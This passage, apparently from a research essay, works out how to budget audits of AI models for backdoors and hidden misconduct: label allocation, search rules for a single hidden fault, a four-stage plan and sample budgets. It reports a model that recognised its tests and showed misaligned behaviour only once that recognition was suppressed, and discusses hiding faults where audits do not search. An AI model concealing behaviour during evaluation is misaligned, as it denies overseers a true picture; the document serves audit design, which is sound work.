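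In the paper's example, each expensive label cost 16 times as much as a cheap score. With 1,000 cheap scores and 50 expensive labels, about 90% of the variance came from the correction. The rule sets the number of expensive labels at about 17% of the number of cheap scores, instead of 5%. For the same money, that would buy roughly 490 cheap scores and 82 expensive labels, and reduce the standard error by about 13%. Because such a large change in the allocation brings only a modest gain, an approximate split is usually good enough.

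At the best split, each kind of measurement accounts for the same share of the variance as of the spending. Here the expensive labels took 44% of the money while the correction caused 90% of the variance, a clear sign that the researchers had bought too few of these labels.

The rule assumes that the cheap measurement is worth having. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge on difficult exam questions. Only six pairings would have needed fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to check the model's answers directly, even if the judge's computation were free. A judge that accepts most answers can have high accuracy when most answers are right, yet be poor at recognising the wrong ones.

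Choi and colleagues also compared ways of dividing human labels among groups of answers. They estimated a model's accuracy from 200 labels, after grouping its answers by how confident it was. Neyman allocation, a standard method from survey statistics, gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers of labels from each group, 2.46 with numbers proportional to group size, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. Neyman allocation requires knowing how much each group varies before labelling it, and here it reduced the error by only 0.05 points compared with proportional allocation.

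### When deeper checks give a worse answer

Examining each item more thoroughly can make the overall conclusion less accurate. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBenchCAD*, studied AI-written programs that generate mechanical parts. They tested whether each part still worked after someone edited its dimensions. An evaluator with a fixed budget can choose more design tasks, more programs for each task, or more edits for each program. The variance of the estimated failure rate is

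T/q + G/(qg) + E(1/k − 1/M)/(qg)

for q tasks, g programs per task and k of M possible edits per program. T, G and E measure how much results vary between tasks, between programs for the same task, and between edits of the same program. Testing more edits reduces only the last term, and it takes money away from q and g, which reduce the others.

On a fixed budget, testing all 16 edits per program instead of 4 leaves less money for generating programs. With GPT-4.1 mini, whose programs cost little to generate, this change cut the number of programs from 184 to 48 and raised the squared error of the estimated failure rate by 69%. The same change reduced the squared error by 58% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose programs each cost 16 times as much as an edit test. A safety auditor has similar choices between more scenarios, more sessions per scenario and closer analysis of each session. Closer analysis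 makes most sense when each session is expensive to produce and easy to misjudge.

Measurements from a preliminary study correctly predicted whether deeper testing would help in 19 of 20 comparisons. But even a small preliminary study required between 28% and 77% of the main evaluation's budget. In the main set of tasks, tuning the allocation to each system was no better on average than always testing all 16 edits. That much tuning is hard to justify for a single audit, but it might be worthwhile for an organisation that runs the same audit on every new model.

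### Searching for one hidden fault

These results concern minimising the error of an average, which is a different goal from finding a single backdoor. Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude worst-case risk from their analysis.

Estimating the overall rate of misconduct and finding individual cases can require very different allocations. Suppose 9,900 transcripts look ordinary and 1% of them contain misconduct, while 100 look strange and half of those do. With 200 labels, Neyman allocation assigns about 190 to ordinary transcripts and 10 to strange ones, which would find about seven cases of misconduct. Labeling all 100 strange transcripts and 100 ordinary ones would find about 51, but would estimate the overall rate less precisely.

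*Multi-Agent Discrete Search with Limited Visibility* (2017) describes detection search as maximising the chance of finding an object within a limited amount of effort. For a single object hidden in one of several boxes, Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, gives a rule that minimises the expected search time. Always look next in the box with the highest value of

(chance that the object is there) × (chance that a look finds it) / (cost of a look).

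Suppose a model has one serious fault, with a 60% chance that it shows in ordinary situations and a 40% chance that it needs a trigger. A round of behavioural tests costs one unit and finds an ordinary fault half the time. A trigger search costs two units and finds a trigger a quarter of the time. The index starts at 0.30 for behavioural tests and 0.05 for the trigger search. Each failed round of tests halves the first number, to 0.15, 0.075 and then 0.0375, so the auditor should switch to the trigger search after three failed rounds. (The common factor from updating the probabilities cancels, so it does not affect the comparison.)

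In practice, the auditor should probably switch sooner. Lidbetter's rule assumes that each look is an independent chance to find the fault, but Littlewood and colleagues argue that a fault that survives one round of tests is likely to be hard for those tests to find. In the sabotage exercise, tripling the auditors' working time from 30 to 90 minutes brought only a small and uncertain improvement. Pooling the reports of everyone who had examined a project still left about half of the planted flaws unnoticed.

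The best way to divide the budget also changes if someone chose where to hide the fault. An attacker who knows that auditors never run a certain kind of search can best hide the fault where only that search would find it. The best response is to search every possible hiding place at least some of the time, in an unpredictable order. An audit team cannot run every method on every model, but it can choose some methods at random and keep the choice secret until the audit starts.

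The square-root rule and Neyman allocation are useful for the parts of an audit that estimate how often something happens. The search index is a better guide for finding a rare fault, though its probabilities are guesses. The main lesson that carries over from the work on depth is that examining one part of the model closely uses money that could have covered another.

### A plan in four stages

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, advises researchers to start with the simplest methods and add complexity only after those fail. For an audit, that advice suggests the following order.

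1. Behavioural tests and data search. The auditor tests the model, reads the most suspicious transcripts and, with access to the training data, searches it for text related to anything odd. Stop the audit here if a finding already settles the decision, or if no remaining method passes the break-even rule. Stop repeating the same tests when their search index falls below that of the next method.

2. Representation and gradient similarity. Attribution needs a query, so this stage requires an example of the bad behaviour, or at least a description of it. Stop if the top-ranked documents explain the behaviour and removing them from a fine-tuning run reduces it. If nobody has found any behaviour to trace, skip attribution and search for triggers instead.

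3. A small curvature pilot with a positive control. Plant documents in a fine-tuned copy of the model, as in section 5's checklist, and rank the data with and without curvature. Count how many documents a reviewer has to read in each list before reaching half of the planted ones. Stop if curvature does not shorten the reading or find planted documents that the earlier methods missed.

4. A full run. Recalculate the break-even rule with the detection rate from the pilot and the cost of confirming any result. Stop if the ranking fails the damping sweep or the retraining test from section 5.

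The third stage has to be a comparison because a pilot is too small to measure a detection chance near 3%. At 95% confidence, a method that misses all five planted problems could still have a detection chance as high as 45%, and showing that the chance is below 3% would take 99 misses in a row. Comparing two rankings of the same documents is useful even with one planted problem, although several are better.

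The control should also resemble the suspected problem. In AuditBench, tools that use the model's internals helped the investigator on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only if those models had the weaker kind of concealment training. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. If an auditor tests curvature on planted documents that state the behaviour openly, a good result may not apply to a problem learned from examples.

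A pilot tends to grow when its first results are ambiguous. Agreeing on a written stopping condition beforehand makes it harder to justify another week of adjusting the damping.

### Three sample budgets

Each auditor below has 1,000 GPU-hours and 60 staff days to audit a model with 70 billion parameters. At the prices assumed in section 5, the GPU-hours cost $3,000 and the staff cost $48,000. Staff time is therefore the scarcer resource, so a method that takes little computation but two weeks of an engineer's time is expensive.

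The table gives GPU-hours first and staff days second. The splits are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Work | Developer with weights and data | Outside evaluator with weights only | Auditor with queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests and reading transcripts | 300 / 22 | 350 / 26 | 750 / 44 |
| Search of the training data | 50 / 8 | None | 0 / 2 |
| Representation and gradient methods | 250 / 8 | 200 / 12 | None |
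| Trigger search | 50 / 4 | 250 / 10 | Part of the behavioural tests |
| Curvature pilot with a positive control | 100 / 6 | 100 / 6 | None |
| Full curvature run, if the pilot succeeds | 50 / 4 | None | None |
| Removal and retraining | 150 / 5 | None | None |
| Practice on public models with planted problems | None | None | 200 / 10 |
| Reserve for exploratory methods | 50 / 3 | 100 / 6 | 50 / 4 |

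#### The developer

Behavioural tests get the most staff time because someone has to read the results. At the reading speed assumed in section 5, a 20,000-token transcript takes about 78 minutes, so 22 days is enough to read about 135. That is 6% of the 2,300 sessions in the kind of audit described in section 2, so although more sessions would be easy to run, staff would not have time to read them.

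The 250 GPU-hours for gradients are based on a fine-tuning set of two million examples. In section 5, preparing gradients for 3.8 million examples on a model of this size took up to 400 GPU-hours, which suggests about 210 for two million. The whole budget is too small to cover the pretraining data, since even the partial scan in section 5 would exceed it.

The full curvature run needs only 50 GPU-hours because it can reuse the stored gradients. It also needs four staff days, mainly for reading documents. If the pilot fails, the GPU-hours and staff days should both go to behavioural tests.

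For retraining, one fine-tuning run over two million examples would take roughly as much computation as the gradients did, so the nine runs recommended in section 5 would use nearly twice the whole budget. With 150 GPU-hours, the developer can instead do nine runs on a sample of about one in fifteen examples that includes the suspicious documents.

#### The outside evaluator with weights only

This evaluator cannot use influence functions because it has no training documents to rank. The gradient and representation row covers reading internal activations and comparing the model with its public base version, if there is one. Trigger search gets 250 GPU-hours because even a simple look-up of candidate strings can require millions of short answers.

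The curvature pilot covers the one use of second derivatives on language models that section 7 found, which is checking whether a shortlisted string bypasses the model's refusals. The evaluator should plant a trigger in a copy of the model and see whether the check distinguishes the trigger from other strings that cause bad behaviour. The check applies only to a shortlist, so the pilot's budget should cover it without a separate full run. If the trigger search produces no shortlist, the evaluator should skip the pilot and spend the money on more tests.

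For this evaluator, a few days spent negotiating access to the fine-tuning data could be worth more than anything in the table.

#### The auditor with query access only

This auditor can't use the 750 GPU-hours, worth $2,250, to look inside the model, and may have to spend the money on queries instead. At the list price in section 2, the output of 2,300 sessions would cost $1,840. If the other models and repeated reading of each conversation triple that cost, $2,250 pays for about 940 sessions. The auditor therefore has to choose scenarios carefully, but can read more than a quarter of the transcripts in full.

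Practice gets 200 GPU-hours and ten days because this auditor has no other way to estimate what the tests miss. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, including smaller 14-billion-parameter versions. A team could investigate several without being told which behaviour each one has, then use its own success rate in the break-even rule. That rate will be too high if the real model's behaviour is harder to detect than that of the practice models.

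The two days under data search are for persuading the developer to run a few text searches and share the results. No time goes to curvature, because computing either the Hessian or the input Hessian from ordinary answers is impractical.

### Should every audit keep a reserve for exploratory methods?

The sample budgets set aside between 5% and 10% of the resources for unproven methods. Methods with a good record earned it on the kinds of problem that people already know how to plant or find, so they may all miss the same other problems. An unproven method that fails differently could therefore be worth more than its average performance suggests. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping alternative safety methods ready in case conditions change, although they mean methods for training AI systems, not for auditing them.

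Supporters can point to research that proved useful in ways its authors might not have predicted. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page on a Stanford University site, lists several examples. In 2013, a method for seeing which parts of an image a network responds to helped its inventors build a leading image classifier. More recently, studies of how language models copy earlier text led to better designs for a competing kind of network. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued more generally that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have passed a test that required results within ten years.

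A reply in the same discussion was that most progress comes from incremental work. Google DeepMind's own experience is a more specific warning. Its interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations. The team now believes it would have learned much faster by testing them on practical tasks. It lowered their priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment, though it still values them for finding things nobody was looking for. Curvature research could easily repeat the mistake of measuring progress by accuracy alone, since section 4 showed that a more accurate approximation of the Hessian does not always give better attribution.

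One of the team's examples can support either side. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Without earlier work on model internals, the audit would have missed this. Yet the best method was very simple, based on a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

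Reserving money to develop new methods may not pay off within a single audit, which has its own client and deadline. Suppose a reserve of 5% of the $51,000 budget, or about $2,550, has a 5% chance of producing a method that finds an extra 2% of serious problems. With the 2% risk and $50 million loss used earlier, that method would be worth $20,000 per audit. The reserve's expected value is then $1,000 per audit, so it loses money if only one audit benefits. Over 20 audits, its expected value is $20,000, nearly eight times the original reserve.

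These invented figures suggest that the organisation running the audits should pay for the reserve, rather than a client who wants an answer about one model. An outside evaluator hired for a single audit has little reason to keep a reserve, but a developer that audits every release has much more, as does an evaluator with a permanent team inside the company.

A reserve also needs a limit. Google DeepMind aims for two weeks of open-ended exploration, followed by a test on a concrete task, and moves on if it cannot find a suitable task. An audit team could require any exploratory method to find a planted problem within those two weeks. A method that succeeds would then be considered for funding in the next audit under the same break-even rule as every other method.
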